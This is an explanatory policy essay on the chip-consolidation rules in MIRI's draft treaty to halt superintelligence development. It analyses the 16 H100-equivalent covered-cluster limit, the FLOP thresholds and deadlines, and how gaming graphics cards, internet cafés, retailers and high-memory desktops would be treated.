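# Exempting Gaming Graphics Cards, Small Clusters and Scientific Supercomputers from AI Chip Surrender

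## What chip surrender means and why some hardware might be left out

Chip surrender, more often called consolidation, is a proposed rule that would require owners of AI chips (processors suited to training or running AI models) to move them to declared facilities. A declared facility is a site that a government has reported to an international technical body and opened to that body's inspectors. The rule is part of proposals for an international halt to the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

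The main draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the size of AI training runs, restrict some research and monitor the great majority of AI chips.

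No such treaty exists, and the political will for one is lacking, according to both the 2025 proposal and the conference version published under the same title in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* on a plan for regular talks and a channel for serious incidents. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement limits training or requires anyone to declare chips.

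MIRI replies in its *Summary* (2026) of the draft that political will is often missing until a crisis or near miss creates it, and that states would approach such a treaty in stages anyway. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numerical limits as best guesses, so these figures are closer to a starting point for negotiation than to a settled rule.

### Why the proposals act on chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, and of these only computing power is hard to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for control through hardware on that difference. Once an algorithm or a dataset has been published, anyone can easily download it and pass it on, even after the original host deletes it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption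 algorithm. A chip is a physical object, so capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else, and whoever holds the chip can switch it off. Inspectors can also count chips and check their specifications, but they can't measure a research team's talent in the same way.

Frontier models need thousands of specialised processors working together, which makes the hardware conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of the advanced ones, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

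Some chips would still be hard to find. Sastry and colleagues concede that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, and that locating a building does not reveal what its computers are doing. Chips are also already being smuggled. Scher and colleagues' rough estimate is that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illicitly. Controlling hardware also comes too late for models that developers have already released, because people can copy the trained parameters like any other file. The draft accepts that people will go on using such models and tries only to prevent large amounts of further training.

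### Measuring computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. Speed is usually measured against the H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and hardware with that capacity counts as one H100-equivalent. Chips can run faster at lower precision, so US export rules and the draft treaty also use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length. With operations counted in trillions, the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

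One hundred H100s running for a day perform about 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP (100 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 86,400 seconds). The draft sets a Monitored Threshold at 10^22 FLOP, above which a training run needs approval, and a Strict Threshold at 10^24 FLOP, above which training runs are banned. The hundred chips would pass the Monitored Threshold after about 28 hours and the Strict Threshold after nearly four months. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in under three hours.

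This calculation is for chips running at full speed, which real training does not achieve. Scher and colleagues assume that chips do useful work at half their maximum rate but use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. These two adjustments cancel, so Scher and colleagues get the same times.

The draft limits accelerator memory as well as speed, to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small sets of chips. Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached to an AI chip, and it restricts how large a model the chip can hold. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. At two bytes for each parameter (a number adjusted during training), that is enough for a model of at most 40 billion parameters, and training takes up several times more space than the parameters alone.

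A cluster is a set of chips kept together or connected so that they can work on one task. Sastry and colleagues count geographically scattered machines as one cluster if they function as a single system, and the draft likewise counts chips that work together over a network. The duty to surrender applies to any set with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which the draft calls a covered chip cluster.

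### What an owner would give up

Surrender under the draft is milder than confiscation. Individuals and organisations would still own their chips and could go on using them for permitted work, such as running existing models. They would lose free physical possession, meaning they could no longer keep the hardware where they like, move or scrap it at will, or run programs on it unobserved.

How disruptive this would be depends on the size of the installation. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it is, in private hands, once it had tamper-evident equipment and adequate physical security. The draft sets no single treatment for clusters of between 1,000 and 10,000. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into a manageable number of larger facilities, and their owners would use them over a network. Scher and colleagues do not consider the move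 overly onerous, because renting computers from cloud companies is already so common. That seems fair for a laboratory that already sends its jobs to a queue, but less convincing for someone whose chip also draws the picture on a screen in the same room, or for a hospital whose data may not leave the building.

Remote access would also come with conditions. Inspectors would monitor chip use continuously, in person or through cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If they could not confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. Any transfer of chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, since a skilled technician might repair it.

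Scher and colleagues expect governments to pay for some of this cooperation. A government could buy chips outright, or it could let owners retain ownership and offer them subsidised electricity in the monitored facility. They see the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause as a possible legal route in the United States, because it lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation.

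Moving chips is partly a stopgap. If chips could report their location and activity in a way their owners could not falsify, many could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues judge that present chips are not secure enough for this, and they expect the technology to need two to five years of development before it could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. Until then, they see destroying chips as the only alternative to bringing them together under inspection.

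### Which hardware might stay outside, and on what grounds

Gaming graphics cards, the most widespread hardware at issue, are made for games and home computers but can also run and train AI models. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Universities and small companies own clusters of a few dozen chips or fewer, often of the same type that the largest AI developers use. National supercomputers are enormous machines that governments bought to forecast weather or simulate physics. The draft's definition of an AI chip could cover hardware from all three groups. It includes graphics processors as a category, allows hardware that can be repurposed for AI to be included, and leaves the exact boundary to an annex.

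A treaty might exempt hardware held in small amounts, such as a university group's dozen H100s in a server room. Sastry and colleagues recommend in general terms that controls concentrate on industrial-scale computing and leave small-scale use alone, and the draft treaty exempts small amounts through its definition of a covered cluster. To apply a size exemption, officials only have to add up capacities. But small amounts can be combined, and MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification warns that close monitoring of large data centres gives would-be cheaters a reason to distribute training across many smaller ones.

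An exemption by kind depends on the type of product instead. A gaming card would stay outside the treaty whoever owned it and, unless the rule also limited numbers, however many they owned. Sastry and colleagues lean this way when they propose to leave out "non-AI compute" and reserve the term AI chip for high-end, data-centre-grade products. In the summary on verification, MIRI likewise considers most ordinary processors and most graphics processors outside data centres too weak to need monitoring for now, though it expects states to move that line as algorithms improve. A manufacturer or customs officer can apply an exemption by kind by identifying the product, without anyone having to enter a home. But product categories depend partly on marketing, so they can become a less reliable guide to a card's capacity for AI work with each new generation.

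A weather supercomputer could claim exemption by use, because it runs forecasts. This claim is by far the hardest to check, because a machine with suitable processors can switch to other work as soon as someone loads a different program, and an inspector can only tell by looking at what is running. The draft makes some concessions based on use but does not exempt such machines from surrender. It allows the technical body to authorise training for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, in some cases above the Strict Threshold. It also provides for more automated checks and less physical access by foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security. Under either concession, the machine remains declared and someone still verifies what it does. A concession on how an owner may use a chip is therefore much safer than an exemption from surrender, and it is often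 enough to address arguments about scientific computing.

### The trade-off

Every exemption leaves some computing unmonitored, and that computing can become more dangerous even if nobody buys another chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has historically fallen threefold each year. If that continued for three years, hardware that negotiators had exempted as harmless could do what once took 27 times as much computation. Single inventions have brought faster gains. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. The draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training largely for this reason, so the safety of its exemption for small clusters depends on how well the research ban works.

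The more hardware a surrender rule covers, the more owners officials must find, the more premises they must enter and the more people must accept the rule. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic information and the concentration of power among the risks of governing hardware. Even Scher and colleagues, who favour far stricter controls, doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

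The two groups disagree about whether defences can handle the risks from hardware left outside the controls. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that if controls cover only AI chips, risky capabilities will gradually come within reach of ungoverned hardware. They would use the time before that happens, and the more powerful chips under supervision, to build defences. Scher and colleagues do not trust defences to keep up, because some technologies may favour the attacker and a single failure to defend against superintelligence could leave no chance to recover. The less a reader trusts defences, the fewer exemptions they will want and the more often they will want those exemptions reviewed.

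A relatively small number of facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, which seems at first to support exemptions. Scher and colleagues would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, but would allow two years to find the smallest covered clusters. Most of the searching would therefore be for a small part of the world's computing power. They warn, however, that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their percentage. One per cent of a very large stock may still be enough for a forbidden training run if somebody can gather the chips in one place or make them work as one machine.

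## The draft treaty that draws the line at 16 H100 chips

If the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, negotiators have to decide how many one place may hold. The draft that Scher and colleagues published on 18 November 2025 sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. The wording around that number has since changed, but MIRI kept the number in its May 2026 summary. A footnote there compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

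Sixteen H100s can stay in their owner's server room, but if the owner adds a seventeenth, all 17 have to go to a declared facility.

### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The definition covers any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, whose total computing capacity or total accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Multiplying that by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824 × 16 = 253,184. Officials would add up the TPP of the individual chips, including gaming cards, so a cabinet of old and new models would still have a single total.

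Manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight, so a lab could keep two full servers, but a third would bring all 24 chips under the treaty. The draft lists three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. Its other examples are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 (a system with 72 chips in one cabinet), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer.

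A cluster is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, even if it is within the capacity limit. Sixteen H100s have exactly that much (16 × 80 gigabytes), so the two limits coincide for H100s. If a chip had the speed of an H100 but twice the memory, eight would reach the memory limit and a ninth would make the set a covered cluster. MIRI added the memory limit in April, in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), after a simulation showed that the capacity limit alone was too weak against training spread over many sites.

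Under the rest of the definition, chips in the same place count as one cluster, whether or not a cable connects them. The draft gives no distance, though the example of the three servers suggests that the unit is a building. If so, two university departments that each keep a dozen H100s on different floors might together hold a covered cluster, though neither bought one. MIRI's *New Report*, the announcement of the draft, describes the limit as one on the chips in any single unmonitored facility. That must be the intended meaning, because the phrase "any set of AI chips", read literally, would cover any 17 H100s in the world. The limit therefore applies to how many chips are kept together, so a firm with many small, unconnected offices could lawfully own far more than 16 H100s.

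Chips in different places count together if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second. At that speed, copying the full memory of one H100 takes about 26 seconds. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than this, so good broadband doesn't make a chip at home part of a cluster. But a fast campus network could cause two laboratories' chips to be counted together even if the laboratories have never run a job together.

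Finally, chips networked to perform workloads together count as one cluster, however slow the connection. This condition is harder to check than the others. An inspector can establish capacity, memory, location and link speed from an inventory and a cabling plan, but needs logs, traffic records or a witness to find out whether two machines have worked on the same model.

### How long 16 chips take

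The limit of 16 chips is based largely on how long they would take to reach the treaty's compute thresholds. An H100 running 8-bit operations at 50% utilization performs 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.58 × 10^16. At that rate, they would reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 operations in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher, so reaching it would take about 731 days, or two years.

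An appendix to the draft repeats the calculation for other sizes and sets a date by which officials should have found the clusters of each size:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned) | Date for finding clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
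| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |

Scher and colleagues call the assumption of 50 per cent useful work "realistic but optimistic". At 25 per cent, all the times double. The two-year figure also assumes that nothing breaks and nobody interrupts the run. They estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, a model whose parameters OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take ten years on 16 H100s.

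The draft also has a training limit that fits the number 16 much less well. It bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the Strict Threshold. This rule covers all training of models that predate the treaty. Sixteen H100s would pass that limit after 73 days.

Exempt owners wouldn't need to train a model from scratch. The draft's commentary estimates that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the parameters of many of them, and the draft leaves people free to use them. Someone with 16 H100s could take a model far beyond anything those chips could produce from scratch and, in ten weeks, do enough further training to reach the prohibited range. The draft's explanation of the 16-chip line gives the times to reach 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but omits this ten-week figure.

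The run would still be unlawful, because the training rules also apply to exempt hardware, and it would have needed approval after the first week. Anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP has to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation to the treaty's technical body, and then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. So the exemption lets an owner train any one model for about a week at full load, and run existing models as much as the hardware allows.

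### Why the authors chose 16

The commentary on the number also appears in the version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It first explains how the number fits with the training limits. People with undeclared chips could reach the Monitored Threshold, but reaching the Strict Threshold would be "somewhat impractical". The authors think training at this scale probably poses minimal risk, provided that the treaty also stops research into better methods.

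The strength of this reason depends on whether the training limits are in the right place. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that nobody knows how much computation would be enough to train a superintelligence. It would be better to limit what models can do, but developers find that out only after training, when a dangerous model may already exist. Past experience can show how a model's error in predicting text falls as training grows, assuming algorithms and data stay the same, but not at what level of error a model becomes able to do AI research on its own. MIRI therefore set the limit below the leading models of the time, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. It describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty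 starts.

The 16-chip line rests on that gamble too. It follows from the Strict Threshold and a judgement that two years is a long enough delay. The same reasoning would have given a line of 160 chips if the ban had been set at 10^25 FLOP with the same two-year delay.

What 16 H100s can do also depends on the date. The thresholds were judged against the algorithms of mid-2025, and MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years after its post. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then by the end of 2026 a set of 16 H100s can do what took about 80 in mid-2025. MIRI adds that newer data point to a much faster decline. The ban was set below the models of mid-2025, which left some room for progress, but part of that room is already gone and no government has started to negotiate.

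The next reason is that the line would barely affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, or about $31,000 each, and the commentary says very few individuals own more than that. Nobody would cross the line by accident by keeping a few old games consoles. This seems right, although the commentary bases it on the price and gives no count of owners. The reason also applies only to individuals, and the owners just above the line are more likely to be laboratories and small firms, as the comparison with a university cluster suggests. The line is fixed in computing capacity, and the price of that capacity has tended to fall. The treaty would slow the fall by restricting research into better AI chips and monitoring their production, but the same capacity may still cost less than $500,000 when the rule is in force.

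The commentary's remaining reason is that small clusters are hard to find. It rates data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably still fairly easy, those with 1,000 as uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 as likely to be quite difficult. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, while 16 need about 11 kilowatts, which is too little for a satellite to pick out.

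The appendix rates each search method by the size of cluster it can find. For a government searching its own territory for a cluster of 16 chips, satellite images and electricity records are no help, while sales records, inspections and interviews are somewhat useful. The highest-rated methods are mandatory reporting, payment for chips that owners bring in, monitoring of the black market, and sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers.

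This explains why MIRI didn't go lower than 16, but it doesn't support 16 itself, because a line that is hard to enforce at eight is also hard to enforce at 17. MIRI acknowledges that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably, and it chose not to give practicality much weight. The commentary mentions a precedent for the opposite choice, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A treaty on chips could likewise exempt everything below 1,000 H100s until detection improves. But an exempt cluster of 1,000 could complete a banned training run in under twelve days, and even one of 100 could do it in four months. If 10^24 FLOP is the right place for the ban, MIRI has good grounds for preferring a line that some people will evade to one that lets people openly keep the hardware for a violation.

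### What exempt owners still may not do

Owners whose chips are exempt from surrender still may not pool or connect them so that they amount to a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The research restrictions also apply to exempt machines.

The draft also bars governments from breaking up, hiding or reassigning a set of chips so that it stops being a covered cluster. A company with 24 H100s therefore couldn't move eight to another building before an inspection and claim that the rest were exempt. The draft is less clear about owners who simply want fewer chips. The rule depends on purpose, and a laboratory that sells eight chips because it needs the money has taken the same physical step as one that sells them to a friendly buyer to get under the limit.

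People could also build new clusters by collecting single chips. Governments would have to make "reasonable" efforts to monitor the sale and collection of AI chips, and the commentary applies this to sales above one H100-equivalent. It rejects a stricter system in which officials register every such chip and every sale. It says that few loose H100s are likely to remain once existing clusters are catalogued, and that whistleblowers should report people who collect them.

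Other provisions are less lenient. Article V requires 14 days' notice and approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, and Article VI forbids sales and transfers that the technical body has not authorised and tracked. Neither article exempts small amounts, and nor does the rule that a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Under a literal reading, a student who sells a single H100-class card to another student needs approval from an international organisation, even though nobody has to register the card. This is less alarming in practice because sales within and between member countries have a presumption of approval. Negotiators would still need to write the threshold of one H100-equivalent into the articles, since it now appears only in the commentary.

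### The deadline for the smallest clusters

Under Article V, every country has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate, inventory and consolidate all its covered clusters. By the same deadline, it must send the technical body a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, which it must then update at least every 90 days.

Appendix D, which describes the search in practice, allows much longer than Article V. Clusters of more than 100 H100-equivalents should be under monitoring by day 100, but the search for those between 16 and 100 runs to the end of the second year. A country that followed this schedule exactly could be in breach of Article V for 20 months, starting on day 121.

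The article requires governments to locate all covered clusters, with no allowance for hidden ones. A charitable reading is that the 120 days might apply to clusters that owners declare, and the two years to finding the rest, since under the appendix owners should have reported all covered clusters by day 100. The commentary gives another possible schedule, in which data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents come in during the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The authors note that any staged approach gives states more chances to hide chips.

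The 20-month difference matters in practice. In the table above, each deadline for finding clusters falls slightly before a cluster of that size could finish a banned run: day 1 against 28 hours, day 10 against 11.7 days, day 100 against 117 days, and the end of year two against 731 days. The deadlines are early enough for clusters just above each line but too late for those just below the next line up. A cluster of 99 H100s may go unfound for two years but would need less than four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it could complete about six banned runs before the appendix's deadline for finding it.

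The 120 days in Article V would nearly close this gap, because 100 chips need 117 days. That is a reason to keep the stricter deadline, but it is doubtful that any government could meet it, since the authors expect little from searches at this scale. A more workable compromise might be to require owners to report within weeks, with serious penalties for failing to do so, and to judge governments on how well they search instead of on whether they find every cluster.

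### Eight, 16 or 64

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that it should be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty text on the book's website sets the limit at 16, but its commentary says the number may have to come down, for instance to eight.

The website defends the lower figure in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. It concedes that such a rule would have drawbacks and treats eight chips as an example. It argues that a limit set too high could kill everyone, while one set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects. There can't be many of them, because nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. The website concludes that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

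This argument has force for anyone who accepts the premise about superintelligence, but it doesn't establish where to stop lowering the limit. The same comparison favours four chips over eight, and one over four, as long as few people are affected. The reasons to stop are that each lower limit covers more owners and that those owners are difficult to find. The website's answer doesn't weigh either problem against the gain in safety. The draft's commentary tries to, so it is the better guide to where the limit should be, even though the limit it reaches is higher.

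*More Was Possible*, Collier's critical September 2025 review of the book, calls the chip proposals draconian. According to Collier, mainstream AI safety organisations think governments can't implement the eight-chip limit, and that it would wreck the global economy if they did. The doubt about implementation is well founded, and MIRI shares much of it even for a limit of 16. The economic objection is a weaker argument against the number itself. Under the draft, chips in declared facilities can go on running existing models, and a data centre with 50,000 chips is affected in the same way whether the limit is eight or 64. Any great economic damage from the treaty would come from its ban on further progress.

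Collier also argues that the limits follow from specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that other systems can't monitor or counter. Someone who expects slower progress, with several competing systems and repeated chances to correct mistakes, has little reason to accept a limit anywhere near this low. The real disagreement seems to be about how AI will develop.

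Another reader accepted the idea of a limit but found 16 chips too strict. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s 1,981 years at 16-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested a larger exemption, under which a permitted cluster would need about 50 years to match the leading models. Allowing for algorithms ten times as efficient, matching them would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 64 H100s could perform in 50 years.

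One author replied that most of the difference came from the target. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and the reader had asked how long it would take to match a model trained with 500 times as much compute. The author also preferred to calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of the chips and by itself cuts the reader's answer from 64 to about 32.

The reader is stricter about delay, wanting 50 years where the draft accepts two, but the draft is stricter about compute, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Combining the 50-year delay with that limit would shrink the permitted cluster to about two-thirds of a single H100. The case for 64 therefore rests entirely on treating the leading models of 2025 as a safe reference point. MIRI rejects that premise. Its post points out that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological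 and chemical weapons, and that there were anecdotal signs of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies.

The reader's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small for a 50-year plan. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they will use it up in a little over two years. At that rate, less than two years of progress would offset the difference between a limit of eight chips and one of 64. If the research ban were widely broken, better algorithms would therefore undo the effect of choosing the lowest proposed limit. If the ban held, even the highest would look much less reckless.

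### Who can change the line, and how fast

The draft allows the 16-chip limit to change. The technical body reviews the definition and can test models trained under the treaty, partly to learn whether the limits still make sense. If the tests show that small amounts of computing now produce more capable models, the body can propose a lower limit. Its head, the Director-General, serves a four-year term and answers to the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China.

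If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the size threshold for a covered cluster immediately, without approval. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council extends it. The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can block an extension. Less urgent changes also start with the technical body, and either government can veto them. Changing the definition does not count as amending the treaty, so it doesn't have to wait for the review conference, which meets every three years.

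Speed matters because algorithms improve quickly. If the required computation falls threefold a year, officials would have to lower the line from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to hold the risk constant. By the first review conference, the line would be at 0.6, below a single H100. The treaty includes the emergency power in case the research ban fails to stop this algorithmic progress.

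The draft doesn't specify how a sudden change to the threshold would affect owners. Suppose the Director-General lowers it to eight chips overnight. A laboratory that lawfully held two eight-chip servers the day before would now have a covered cluster. The 120-day consolidation period starts when the treaty enters into force, so it may have ended years earlier. The laboratory couldn't separate the servers, because the draft forbids breaking up clusters, and moving the chips to a declared facility requires 14 days' notice. The emergency change might then lapse two weeks after the move, and the draft has no provision for returning the chips to the laboratory.

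A grace period would help, as would a rule that lets owners of newly covered clusters register them and keep them where they are until the Executive Council has decided. Neither would weaken the treaty much. Even under the paper's optimistic assumptions, 16 chips could get only about 4 per cent of the way to 10^24 FLOP in thirty days. They could, however, get 41 per cent of the way to the limit on post-training, so during that month inspectors would have good reason to ask what the chips were running.

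## Gaming graphics cards and powerful home computers

Hardly anyone keeps an H100 at home, so most people would need to convert the draft's limit into gaming cards to tell whether it affected them. The fastest gaming card is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 and will probably remain the fastest for some time. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* (1 December 2026) reports a rumour that the next generation won't arrive before 2028.

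### How a gaming card compares with an H100

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specifications give a headline figure of 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, which isn't directly comparable to the H100's 989 trillion. The RTX 5090 figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers without the shortcut.

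The draft's formula for total processing performance (TPP) excludes sparsity, so an official would halve 3,352 and multiply by four bits, which gives 6,704. The card's 16-bit speed gives the same result. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces RTX 5090 for $1,999, 5070 for $549* lists that speed as 838 trillion operations a second, almost certainly with sparsity, so the comparable speed is 419 trillion, which is multiplied by 16. One RTX 5090 thus has about 42 per cent of the computing capacity of an H100, and it takes 38 of them to exceed the draft's limit of 253,184. An official who forgot to halve the figure would wrongly conclude that 19 were enough.

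The gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, so 40 cards reach the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit and a 41st exceeds it. The card's memory is also slower. It transfers 1.8 terabytes a second, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*, while the H100's transfers 3.35.

The RTX 5090 falls furthest behind the H100 in the speed of its links to other chips. H100s in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, at up to 900 gigabytes a second. The RTX 5090 has only an ordinary PC's PCIe Gen5 slot, which carries about 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, so a room full of gaming cards would spend more time waiting than a set of H100s with the same total TPP. The draft adds up TPP regardless of link speed, and to that extent overstates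 what gaming cards can do.

When NVIDIA launched the gaming card at $1,999, an H100 cost about $31,000, and a unit of computing capacity cost less than a sixth as much on the gaming card. Much of that advantage has since disappeared. *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, published by Tom's Hardware on 15 November 2026, put the cheapest card at Newegg, a large American retailer, at $6,599. Thirty-eight cards would have cost about $76,000 at the launch price and would cost about $251,000 now. Both sums are well below the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues cite as a reason why hobbyists would not cross the line. Hobbyists probably still would not cross it, because very few want 38 graphics cards, but price deters them less than the H100 figure suggests.

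The table below extends the calculation to the cheaper cards of the same generation. Memory sizes and speeds are from PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*. Prices are launch prices, except the H100's, which is from mid-2025.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 | RTX 5080 | RTX 5070 Ti | RTX 5070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 989 | 419 | 225 | 176 | 124 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 6,704 | 3,602 | 2,812 | 1,976 |
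| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Price | about $31,000 | $1,999 | $999 | $749 | $549 |
| Number that exceeds 253,184 TPP | 17 | 38 | 71 | 91 | 129 |
| Number that exceeds 1,280 gigabytes | 17 | 41 | 81 | 81 | 107 |

The two cheapest cards reach the treaty's memory limit before its limit on computing speed, so a room full of mid-range gaming PCs would be covered with fewer machines than if only speed counted.

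### A gaming PC, a café, a shop and three large desktops

All of this assumes that gaming cards are AI chips, which the draft leaves unclear. Its definition includes graphics processors but also describes AI chips as "designed primarily for AI computations", which would leave gaming cards out. In their notes, Scher and colleagues prefer not to rely on that distinction. They call for monitoring chips that could train or run AI models and together exceed the size limit. On that reading, gaming cards count as AI chips.

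A gaming PC with one RTX 5090 uses less than 3 per cent of either limit, so its owner may keep it at home without declaring it. On the draft's assumptions about speed, the card would need about nine months at full load to reach the Monitored Threshold and about 75 years to reach the Strict Threshold. However, the rules on transfers and disposal have no minimum size, so they would apply if the owner passed on or disposed of the card. A minimum of one H100-equivalent would let people sell one or two RTX 5090s freely, but not three, which total 1.27 H100-equivalents.

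An internet café is a harder case. Suppose one has 100 gaming PCs in a room, each with an RTX 5070. Together they have about 12.5 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and 1,200 gigabytes of memory, which is under both limits, but seven more PCs would put the café over. With the RTX 5070 Ti, which cost $200 more per card at launch, the total would be 17.8 H100-equivalents and 1,600 gigabytes, and the café would hold a covered chip cluster. This is true even if the PCs run only games, because chips in the same place count together regardless of their use.

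If the owner of such a café ran all 100 RTX 5070 Ti cards day and night on a forbidden training run, reaching the Strict Threshold would take about 22 months, and longer over an ordinary office network. With RTX 5090s, the café would have 42 H100-equivalents and could in theory finish in nine months. That is substantial computing power, but to use it the owner would have to close the business, which customers would notice.

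The café could comply with the draft in two ways, both awkward. It could move its cards to a declared facility and stream the games back to its screens, since the draft would relocate any covered cluster below 1,000 H100-equivalents. Or it could become a declared facility itself. Article VII lets inspectors adjust their checks to the likelihood that a site will be used for AI, which would justify light checks on a room of gamers. But Article V forbids governments to keep AI chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and a country with thousands of large cafés might break that rule by declaring them all. The draft doesn't specify which article takes precedence.

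The definition's oddest result is that 38 unsold RTX 5090s in a shop's storeroom would be a covered chip cluster, because chips don't have to be switched on or even unpacked to count. The draft's reference to "effective" computing capacity probably does not exclude boxed cards, since the draft calculates that capacity by adding up the TPP of the individual chips and treats even broken chips as working. The shop would have to keep its stock in a declared facility, register the serial numbers and give 14 days' notice of each sale. Selling the cards individually would also split up a covered cluster, which the draft forbids if the purpose is evasion. Ordinary trade is presumably not evasion, but the articles contain no exception for it.

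Some home computers have little computing speed but a great deal of memory. In 2025 Apple began selling a Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, shared by the main processor and the graphics processor. It is far slower than an H100. But if shared memory counts as accelerator memory, a term the draft never defines, a small film studio with three of these computers would have 1,536 gigabytes and exceed the memory limit.

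Shared memory arguably should count, since the graphics processor can use most of it to hold a model. But counting it would extend the rule much further than anyone surely intended. The draft's list of AI chips includes NPUs, the small AI circuits in many new laptops and phones, which also share memory with the main processor. An office with 81 such laptops of 16 gigabytes each would have 1,296 gigabytes and count as a covered chip cluster. An annex could avoid this by counting memory only on chips above a minimum speed. That would also exempt the large desktops, which seems tolerable in a treaty about training, because training a big model on such slow machines would take far too long to be worth hiding.

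### Buying a new card after the treaty

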